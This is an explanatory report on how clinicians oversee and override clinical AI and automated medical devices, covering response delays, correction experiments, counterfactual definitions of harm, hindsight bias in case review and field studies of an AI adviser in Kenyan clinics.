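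A hospital needs to know what share of corrections come too late to prevent harm, because the average delay can hide them. Suppose an error must be corrected within an hour to prevent harm, and staff correct nine errors out of ten after 20 minutes and the tenth after five hours. The mean delay is 48 minutes, which is within the hour, but one patient in ten is still harmed.

### Approving an action or monitoring a device

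In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025), a human "in the loop" makes every change to the treatment. A human "on the loop" sets the starting dose, its limits and basic rules, then monitors a device that changes the dose by itself. Many systems fall between these two. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* describes a range from software that only advises, through pumps that wait for a clinician's confirmation, to controllers that act alone but have an emergency override.

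When a clinician has to approve each action, a slow review delays the right doses, though it doesn't make a wrong one more dangerous. If one recommended dose in 100 is wrong, the approval step may protect one patient while the other 99 wait. The wait hardly matters for a repeat prescription, but it could be serious for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Approval also doesn't catch actions the AI fails to recommend, and the patient's condition may worsen until someone notices the omission.

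A device that acts by itself can give a wrong dose before anyone has checked its decision. Dose limits set in advance are an important protection because they cap how much harm the device can do before someone notices.

*A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes closed-loop systems that adjust propofol, a sedative, according to the bispectral index, a score of brain activity. These systems need not contain a learned model, but taking over from one poses the same problem as taking over from a clinical AI. When the signal quality falls below 50%, the system holds the drug at its most recent concentration and alerts the nurse. It resumes adjusting the dose once the signal is good.

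Holding the last setting gives the nurse time if that setting was about right. But if the signal fails while the system is raising the dose for an agitated patient who is just settling down, the patient could become too deeply sedated before the nurse arrives, although the system caps the concentration.

An alarm like this also covers only the failures the device can detect. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* argues that a system giving intravenous fluids should call the clinician when the patient does not respond as expected, much as an autopilot hands control back to the pilot. But if a sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading, the device may raise no alarm, and the first visible sign may be the patient's deterioration. Researchers who study automated cars call this a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues,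 2020) found that drivers' response times after silent steering failures varied with the severity of the failure. A single "takeover time" would probably be misleading for a medical device too.

Few studies seem to have directly measured how clinicians take over from a failing device. The closest clinical comparison is a simulation, *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, in which 20 anesthesiologists managed a patient who began to bleed. The automated system started giving fluid significantly earlier than they did and kept the heart's output higher. Senior doctors did not get significantly better results than residents. Nobody had to take over from a faulty device, but the result suggests that a fast device may respond to a change, rightly or wrongly, before its supervisor has recognized it.

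Some takeovers are quick because the remedy is obvious. *Roboclock* cites alarm logs in which alarms for unintended ventilator disconnections lasted 23 seconds on average, and the nurse only has to reconnect the tube. Taking over a drug infusion needs more thought. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires enough awareness of the situation, so a nurse called to a pump has to find out what it has been giving and why.

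The patient then has to recover under manual control. According to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, intensive care nurses with detailed instructions for adjusting norepinephrine needed a median of 32 minutes to reach the blood pressure goal, and a quarter of cases took more than 65 minutes. If a controller let a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously low, a nurse who reached the bedside within a minute could still need half an hour to restore it, although the nurses in these cases were not taking over from a failed device.

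Earlier warnings would leave more time to act, but they tend to bring more false alarms. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tested software that predicts when a robot steering a wire through blood vessels is about to fail. In computer simulations, it detected at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. On physical models, the predicted risk also rose during successful runs, often past the warning threshold. In the insulin simulations, the monitors with the longest average warning warned about 40 minutes earlier than the monitor with the best recovery, but less consistently.

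### What delay costs in sepsis

The best-known evidence on prompt responses to clinical AI comes from TREWS. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics.

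In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply mortality of about 17.6% without prompt confirmation and 14.3% with it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients.

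All of these patients had sepsis, so the alerts were right. The study therefore compares prompt responses to correct alerts with late or absent responses. It suggests what harm may result when clinicians delay acting on a correct alert or dismiss it, but it doesn't show whether they can override a wrong one.

The difference in mortality may also have other causes, because nobody assigned patients at random to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster on well-staffed wards, where patients receive better care in other ways. They may also have been slower when symptoms were unusual, and such patients can be harder to treat. The analysis adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but it could adjust only for recorded differences.

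A modest difference between the groups could produce the whole result. Suppose that patients with unusual symptoms have a mortality rate of 30% and all others 13%, and that the adjustment misses this. If patients with unusual symptoms make up 10% of the prompt group and 30% of the other group, mortality would be 14.7% in the prompt group and 18.1% in the other. The gap would be 3.4 percentage points even if prompt confirmation saved nobody. If clinicians instead responded fastest to the sickest patients, the true benefit would be larger than the study found.

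Some later accounts lose this distinction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. CIDRAP more carefully reports that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. All the patients in the main comparison had alerts, so this figure does not measure the effect of installing the system, though readers could mistake it for that.

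Randomized trials of other sepsis alerts avoid this confounding, and their results are mixed:

| Trial | Effect on treatment | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| 598 emergency patients, early warning flag plus a message to a pharmacist | Median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours | Median days alive and out of hospital, by day 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1 |
| 574 patients at a Thai hospital, machine-learning alert | Share given antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4% | – |
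| 1,377 patients at risk of late care, automated pages to clinicians | Share who received the recommended care rose from 17.1% to 22.7% | Mortality 8.4% with pages, 8.3% without |
| Septic-shock alert, switched on at different sites in random order | 39.0% against 38.9% received early treatment | No material effect on shock |

The 2026 review describes the first two trials. The third is *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, and *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes the fourth, a trial by Scott and colleagues.

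An alert can save time only at a step where care was being delayed. In the Thai hospital, the median time from triage to antibiotics was already short at 50 minutes, and the alert reduced it to 46. In the trial by Scott and colleagues, the alert made almost no difference to who received early treatment, so it is unlikely to have prevented many cases of shock.

Attaching an action to the alert may help. The same summary describes a hospital where a high deterioration score triggered an alert and a meeting between nurse and physician. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise be very similar. The alert and meeting were associated with a rate of escalations in care that was 10.4 percentage points lower. That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and it doesn't separate the effect of the alert from that of the meeting.

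### What follows a correction

After a wrong action is stopped, the patient still needs the right care. The robot study tested pulling the wire back automatically when the predicted risk stayed high, but it had no matched runs without this response, so it is unclear whether it helped. According to the paper, pulling back could prolong the procedure, make the wire touch the vessel wall repeatedly or interrupt a robot that was about to recover without help.

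Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, examined what happens after someone corrects an AI system that makes a series of decisions about the same patient. They used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records) and 108 teaching cases. They replayed each case in stages, giving an AI system only the evidence available by then. At each stage the system proposed tests and treatments and recommended whether to send the patient home.

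Of the runs on the Chinese hospital's cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision, which the study defines as one with moderate or severe potential harm. The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. A clinician who checked only the final diagnosis would have approved these runs, days after some of the chances to intervene had passed.

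To test corrections, the researchers stopped each run at its first error that called for action. They then continued it four times from exactly the same point, with different feedback:

- no feedback
- a bare rejection, which told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider
- a structured correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason
- the same correction written as ordinary prose

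Each continuation covered the next two stages. Clinicians then rated a sample of 150 first errors and everything that followed, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

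The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors, so the content of the correction mattered far more than its format. A bare rejection did almost nothing to get the system to fix its error. Chen and colleagues conclude that being able to veto an output is not enough to oversee a series of decisions. That seems right for software that continues on its own after a rejection. On a ward, though, a veto still stops the wrong order from reaching the patient, and the clinician can then write the correct one.

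Resolving the error often did not make the rest of the patient's care safe. After a structured correction, only 39.6% of cases ended in safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made at least a defensible next decision and caused no new potentially unsafe problem within two stages. In another 21.4%, it resolved the error but then caused a new problem. In about 13%, it resolved the error but its next decision was not defensible, and in the remaining 26% it did not resolve the error. An evaluator who counted only resolved errors would therefore report a success rate almost twice the rate of safe recovery.

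The share of errors resolved was 48.8 percentage points higher after structured corrections than after bare rejections, but the share of cases with new problems was also 10.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). The error was resolved and the decision at the next stage was defensible and safe in 56.0% of cases after a correction and 15.0% after a rejection, so the new problems are not a reason to prefer bare rejections.

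No clinician worked with the AI systems during the experiment, and no patient received the care the systems proposed. A language model drafted the corrections for the study. Clinicians later rated 72% of them clinically valid and judged that 9% introduced a new risk. A doctor at the bedside might write better corrections, or might write only "no, wrong dose". The patient records were also fixed, so if a system ordered a test that the real hospital had never done, it got no result.

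All the errors from MIMIC-IV and the teaching cases came from four systems built on open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Stronger models might identify the error from a rejection alone or handle corrections more safely.

### How a correction becomes outdated

A correction can be right when someone writes it and wrong a day later. Suppose an AI system recommends a blood pressure drug for a patient whose pressure is already dangerously low, and a doctor tells it to stop the drug for that reason. The next day the pressure is high again, but the system still withholds the drug, citing the doctor's instruction without checking whether the reason for it still applies.

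Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study. Claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21% of the new potentially unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, such claims would account for about 4 of the 10.5 extra points. Outdated corrections may therefore explain about a third of the added risk. One of several possible causes of the rest is that a system that has accepted a correction may propose more tests and treatments, each of which could be wrong.

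Chen and colleagues want future experiments to follow patients longer after a correction and to trace each new unsafe decision to the information that led to it. They cannot tell from their current data whether the systems copied an outdated reason or made an unrelated mistake.

### Disagreement about harm

The clinicians who rated these cases often disagreed, especially about harm. Three raters from a pool of ten people with clinical backgrounds judged each decision, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement in the main audit was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically valid and 0.23 on how harmful it could be.

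In a separate pilot, all ten raters assessed the same 50 first errors. They agreed barely more than chance on which decisions were unacceptable (0.04), and only somewhat more on which could cause at least moderate harm (0.16) and which contained any error (0.28).

An automated judge selected the 150 errors, and the clinicians confirmed only 84 of them. In the other 66 cases, the "correction" may have targeted an acceptable decision, making it more like a false override. The results were similar when Chen and colleagues looked only at the 84 confirmed errors. Compared with bare rejections, structured corrections resolved 54 percentage points more errors and were followed by new problems more often, by 11 percentage points.

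The differences between kinds of feedback are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The raters did not know which feedback a system had received, so their disagreements should mostly obscure differences between groups rather than create them. The 39.6% rate of safe recovery, however, depends on where the raters set the boundary between mild and moderate harm.

The automated judge rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' ratings implied 23.5%. In the Chinese hospital's cases, the risk of new problems was higher after a structured correction than after a bare rejection, by about 17 percentage points according to the judge and 9 according to the clinicians.

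## Whether an override prevented harm

Harm prevented is the difference between what happened to a patient after an override and what would have happened to the same patient if the clinician had followed the AI:

harm prevented = harm if the clinician follows the AI − harm after the override

A negative result means the override did harm. Each patient gets only one of the two treatments, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it also applies to every drug and operation. A hospital's records can show that a doctor cut an insulin dose from 40 units to 4 and that the patient went home well, but not what 40 units would have done.

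### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI tool recommends twice the right dose of a blood thinner, and a pharmacist halves it. If the patient would have tolerated the double dose, the override was right but prevented no harm. Nobody can know this about one patient, but the risk across many patients may be known. If a double dose causes a serious bleed in one patient out of 20, 100 such overrides prevent about five bleeds. The other 95 were equally good decisions but prevented no harm. A hospital that reported all 100 as "harm prevented" would be counting potential harm and would overstate the benefit 20-fold.

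In another hospital, an AI tool advises sending home a patient with chest pain. The doctor admits the patient instead and treats a heart attack, but a week later the patient dies of an unrelated stroke. If the patient would otherwise have died at home that night, the override gained a week of life. Counting days alive would show this gain, but counting deaths within 30 days would show no harm prevented. Evaluators should therefore choose the outcome and the follow-up period before looking at any cases. The cause of the later death also matters. If the patient had died of an infection caught on the ward, the admission would have contributed to the death.

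An override can also replace one harm with another. For example, a doctor might reject an AI recommendation to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug that would have caused a brain bleed but saved the use of the patient's right arm. Calculating the net harm prevented requires scoring both injuries on the same scale. If the bleed scores 8 and the paralyzed arm 3, the override prevented 5 points of harm. Recording only bleeds would raise that figure to 8, and recording only paralysis would make the override look harmful.

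### A formal definition

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical definition. They start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if and only if the person would have been better off without it. They then compare the action with a chosen "default action" and keep losses and gains separate:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

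benefit = average of max(0, utility under the action − utility under the default)

Utility here means how good the outcome is for the patient. Benefit minus harm equals the average utility of the action minus the average utility of the default.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so average outcomes are the same. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients and benefits 40%. Treatment 1 benefits 30% and harms none. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

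The obvious default to compare an override with is following the AI. Relative to that default, overrides can both prevent harm and cause it. One group of doctors might save 30 patients per 1,000 overrides and kill none, while another saves 40 and kills 10. Both groups save a net 30 patients, but many patients would prefer the first group.

The choice of default matters most when a clinician accepts a wrong output. If the default is following the AI, accepting its dose does no harm, because the action and the default are identical. The same decision may do a lot of harm compared with what a competent doctor would normally prescribe. Richens and colleagues suggest a standard clinical policy as the default for negligent medical decisions. That default is better for assigning blame, but following the AI is the right default for measuring what overrides achieve.

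Under the simple counterfactual account, a doctor who corrects an overdose prevents no harm if a pharmacist would have caught it an hour later, because the patient would have been fine anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, criticize the counterfactual account for considering only this "but-for" kind of causation. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second version of their definition, which can hold the pharmacist's actual behavior fixed. Since the pharmacist did not step in, the doctor's override then counts as preventing harm. A hospital deciding whether it needs both checks should still use the simple but-for version, because in this case removing the doctor's check would not have harmed the patient.

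### An objection to counterfactual harm

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call decisions based on such comparisons "dangerously misguided". They object that even a perfect randomized trial cannot show how many individuals a treatment harmed. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. If these were the recovery rates with overrides and with the AI's advice, the overrides might have helped 28% of patients and harmed nobody. They might also have helped 49% and harmed 21%, if no patient would have recovered both with an override and without one. The trial data would be the same in both cases and in every case between them.

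They also object on ethical grounds that someone who gives harm more weight than benefit will sometimes choose the option with fewer recoveries. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, overrides save ten and kill six. If a hospital counts each death caused by an override twice, the overrides score 10 − 12 = −2, so it bans them, and four more patients per 1,000 die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point about policies in general. They describe an alternative definition, "interventionist" harm, in which a patient is harmed by getting the treatment with the worse expected outcome, given what is known about that patient. By that definition, a double dose of blood thinner would have been harmful even to the patient who would have tolerated it.

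In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend giving harm extra weight. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over everything that could have happened to the patient, instead of only what did happen. They also argue that the right weights depend on the setting, so a rule that looks absurd in Russian roulette may be reasonable for a judge who wants to avoid detaining people needlessly.

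This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. Koch and colleagues accept that trial data can determine the score only for a limited class of weightings, which excludes counting caused deaths twice. A hospital can estimate the net harm its overrides prevent without settling this dispute. It should be much more cautious about stating how many patients the overrides saved and how many they injured, since it can usually give only a range. The practical disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. In their 2024 *Rejoinder* to critics, Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

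### Asking experts what would have happened

Adjudication is the most direct way to estimate what would have happened without an override. Reviewers read the patient's record, decide whether the AI output was wrong and judge what harm, if any, it would have caused. They can answer in probabilities, since some patients might have tolerated the error. If they give each of 20 overrides a 30% chance of having prevented a serious injury, the estimate is six injuries prevented.

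But reviewers usually know how the case ended, and this affects their judgment. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where anesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

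Newer experiments have found the same bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. They gave an average of 6.26 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one. Scores of 5 or less meant insufficient performance, so the bad outcome brought the average close to a fail. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, a study of 191 doctors, found the bias in three of four cases, but not in a case about a headache in which the care had been excellent.

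Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is probably not enough. In early experiments on this bias, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated decisions higher after good outcomes, even though those who were asked said outcomes should not count. In gambles, people also thought better of a choice when the option not taken turned out badly. A reviewer who learns that a similar patient died after a clinician followed the AI might overrate an override for the same reason.

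Good outcomes can also mislead reviewers. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2024) gave scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians, who were more willing to continue a dubious treatment if symptoms had improved slightly after it began, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. Reviewers could similarly credit an override for the recovery of a patient who would have recovered anyway.

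A commentary on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety site, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and using an independent panel with a structured method. Hiding the outcome works well for deciding whether the AI output was wrong, which depends only on the information available at the time. It is less suitable for deciding what effect the output would have had, because later evidence can help reviewers judge that. For example, a blood test taken the next day might show that the patient's kidneys were failing and could not have cleared the drug. Reviewers could record their judgment of the output before seeing the later evidence. They may still disagree, as the raters in the study by Chen and colleagues often did about harm.

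### Comparing overridden and accepted cases

A hospital could avoid expert judgment by comparing outcomes after overrides with outcomes after acceptances. This takes little effort, but as with the TREWS sepsis alerts, patients are not assigned to the two groups at random. Clinicians are more likely to depart from a standard recommendation when the patient is unusually ill.

In an invented example, an AI tool recommends a standard dose for 1,000 patients, and doctors override it for 100 of them. With the standard dose, 20% of frail patients and 2% of others die. An override halves both rates.

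| | Frail patients | Other patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrides | 60 | 40 | 6.4 | 6.4% |
| Doctor accepts | 90 | 810 | 34.2 | 3.8% |

The overrides halved deaths among those 100 patients, but the simple comparison makes them look dangerous. Comparing frail patients only with other frail patients would fix this if the record shows who is frail. That often isn't enough, because doctors also react to things the record leaves out, such as a patient looking gray and confused.

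Some outcomes are also missing because of the override, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose an AI tool recommends biopsies for 100 thyroid nodules, and doctors do 80, which reveal 20 cancers. Nobody knows how many of the other 20 nodules are cancerous. If the rate is the same as among the biopsied nodules, the doctors missed five cancers, but if they chose well, they may have missed none. An evaluator who leaves those 20 nodules out of the analysis loses every case in which the doctors overrode the tool. Longer follow-up helps, but a slow-growing cancer may go undetected for years.

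Natural experiments can reduce the confounding. If the doctor a patient sees depends on the staff schedule, evaluators can compare patients of doctors who override often with patients of doctors who rarely do. Researchers have used a similar approach to study judges who differ in strictness. The two groups of patients should be about equally ill, but the doctors may differ in other ways. If those who override more are also more experienced, their patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the overrides.

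### Randomizing who sees the AI's advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids part of the selective labels problem. The method randomizes whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. A person makes the decision either way, so the method can be used even where the law requires a human decision.

A made-up trial illustrates the method. In it, clinicians decide whether to treat patients for a suspected infection. The correct decision is to treat only those who would deteriorate without treatment.

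| | AI output shown | AI output hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 300 | 350 |
| Untreated patients who stayed well | 660 | 600 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorated | 40 | 50 |

When clinicians saw the AI output, they missed ten fewer patients per 1,000 who needed treatment. Unnecessary treatments are harder to compare, because nobody knows how many treated patients would have stayed well anyway. But randomization means that about the same number of patients in each group would stay well without treatment. If 60 more of these patients per 1,000 went untreated in the group with AI, clinicians must have treated 60 fewer unnecessarily. Showing the AI output therefore prevented 70 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, although the total number of wrong decisions in each group is unknown.

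Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They analyzed 1,891 first arrests, and in a random half of them the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. Showing the recommendation did not significantly reduce the share of wrong decisions or clearly help the judge override it correctly.

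The trial design measures the effect of showing clinicians the AI's advice. This effect can be good even when their overrides are poor. To measure the overrides, evaluators would have to compare clinicians using the AI with the AI alone, and the design gives only a range for that difference. If clinicians override 50 outputs and five of those patients die, between none and all 50 might have died had the clinicians followed the AI. The net effect of the overrides is therefore somewhere between five deaths caused and 45 prevented. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using data from both trial groups, but the ranges stay wide unless clinicians and the AI mostly agree.

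The method also counts a decision as correct if the patient would have deteriorated without treatment, even if the treatment could not have helped. It assumes that the AI affects patients only through the decision under study. This would be false if nurses also saw the score and checked high-risk patients more often. Finally, it assumes that showing the advice in one case doesn't change decisions in others, but a doctor who learns something from the AI may treat later patients differently.

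A trial in which some patients always get what the AI recommends could fill the main gap. Sarvet and Stensrud explain how to combine trial data with data from ordinary practice, where clinicians choose freely. Suppose 5% of patients die when everyone gets the AI's dose. In ordinary practice, doctors accept the dose for 90% of patients, of whom 4% die. Mortality among the other 10% would therefore have been 14% on the AI's dose, because 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. If only 9% of them die after the doctors' overrides, the overrides prevent five deaths per 100 overridden patients. Simply comparing 9% with 4% would have wrongly suggested that the overrides caused harm.

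This calculation requires similar patients in both settings. The bigger obstacle is ethical, since few doctors would agree to give a dose they believed was dangerous. A trial like this seems more realistic for low-risk decisions, such as when to schedule a routine scan.

### What research on alert overrides can teach

Researchers have studied the link with injuries longest for alert overrides, in which a person dismisses the computer's warning, usually about a medication.

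Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians dismissed between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked at adverse drug events found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In one intensive care study, the rate was 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

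| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate alert overrides | Events per 100 appropriate alert overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Drug allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |

Inappropriate alert overrides probably caused some of the difference, since overdoses do injure people, but the odds ratio doesn't show how much. If they caused all of it, there would be about one extra event for every seven inappropriate overrides. But patients with failing organs may get more inappropriate prescriptions and also have more complications for other reasons. The count includes "potential" as well as definite events, and the facts that make an override inappropriate, such as a high dose for weak kidneys, may also lead reviewers to record a potential event. If the reviewers knew what had happened to the patient,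 hindsight could have strengthened the association further. Both groups consist of alert overrides, so the study also doesn't show what happened when clinicians followed a similar alert.

A judgment that an alert override was appropriate is also weak evidence of what happened next. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 dismissed warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They judged 68.2% of the alert overrides appropriate, based mainly on the known risks of each drug pair. They then checked the records for the actions clinicians had promised when dismissing the alerts. Clinicians had said they would monitor the patient in 121 cases but did so in only 43. They carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate cases, so only 43% of all 496 alert overrides were both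 appropriate and followed through. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who dismissed alerts most often, and the study did not measure injuries.

Software logs can be misleading about whether an override took place. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, reviewed 382 alerts in a Korean emergency department. According to the logs, physicians changed their order after 182 of the alerts. But the records showed that in at least 155 of those cases, the physician had kept the order in effect or prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

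Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate, but nearly all of those responses consisted of ignoring false alarms. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, and physicians responded appropriately to 13 of them. Agreement between the reviewers was also weak, at 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Much of this method would work for clinical AI. Evaluators can write criteria for each kind of output before they see the cases, review accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, and check later orders to find out what the patient received. The event rates don't apply to AI, because dismissing a drug warning leaves the clinician's original order in place, while overriding an AI recommendation replaces it with something else. Reviewing AI output may also be harder. Reviewers can look up the known hazard named in a drug alert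 and know which injury to search for in the record, but a risk score from a learned model often doesn't identify a hazard or an injury.

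## What live deployments have shown

The most detailed field evidence on how clinicians handle AI advice probably comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Three studies there have examined versions of the same tool, a language model built into the patient record to advise clinicians.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and can diagnose and prescribe independently. The tool, AI Consult, sends their notes, with patients' identifying details removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which generates feedback. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, the clinician clicked a button to ask for advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the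 diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a critical one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can then keep their plan.

The tool comments on the clinician's own plan, as a drug warning does, so a clinician who closes a red alert and keeps the plan has made both an alert override and an override of the AI. This can protect the patient if the advice was bad, or leave the clinician's mistake in place if the advice was good.

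### Harmful advice in the records

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the first version of the system. Kenyan physicians compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians adopted it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42, so it appeared in 67 final records. Clinicians left it out of the other 48, a catch rate of 42%.

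Some of the tool's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to recognize. For example, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, but that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level. Other mistakes were more persuasive, and in one case the clinician followed harmful advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the initial notes. The tool's advice led clinicians to remove the risk in 67 of these cases and reduce it in 51, though the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated. In another 362 cases, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

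Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%), but this comparison may be misleading because inertia could explain much of the gap. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who does nothing counts as adopting advice like that, but has to change the plan to adopt a helpful correction.

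These numbers, including the 118 cases of reduced potential harm, come from clinicians' notes, which may not match the treatment patients received. A note can list a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock or the patient never takes. A correction to the note can also come too late to affect treatment, because some Penda clinicians used to write up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. A change that seems to follow the AI's advice may also be a decision the clinician had already made but not yet typed.

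Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose consultations included harmful advice, and found no adverse outcomes. This is reassuring, but even if the records would have revealed every injury, finding none among 67 patients is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 4%. The evidence is also limited because only one physician judged whether the advice was harmful in most consultations, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 cases with major concerns.

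### Fewer errors in the notes

When Penda introduced the second version, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

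The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. The published results imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so they may have applied a strict standard. Blinding makes the difference between the groups more credible than either error rate, as in the study by Chen and colleagues.

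A systematic bias is harder to rule out. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A rater might find fewer faults in a fuller note even if the patient received the same care. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger, at 19% to 22%, when language models rated the notes. Clinicians had spent weeks writing notes that a language model checked, and Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reduction could be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work toward it.

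Comparing the tool's final assessments with raters' findings gives some idea of how often clinicians were right to ignore the tool. The study could include visits in the comparison group because the tool also ran there, hidden from clinicians. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final assessment of treatment was red. In the other 32%, keeping the plan may have been reasonable. Raters also found an error in 34% of visits where the assessment was green, so a green tick was weak evidence that the treatment was right, and a clinician who relied on it could have missed many problems.

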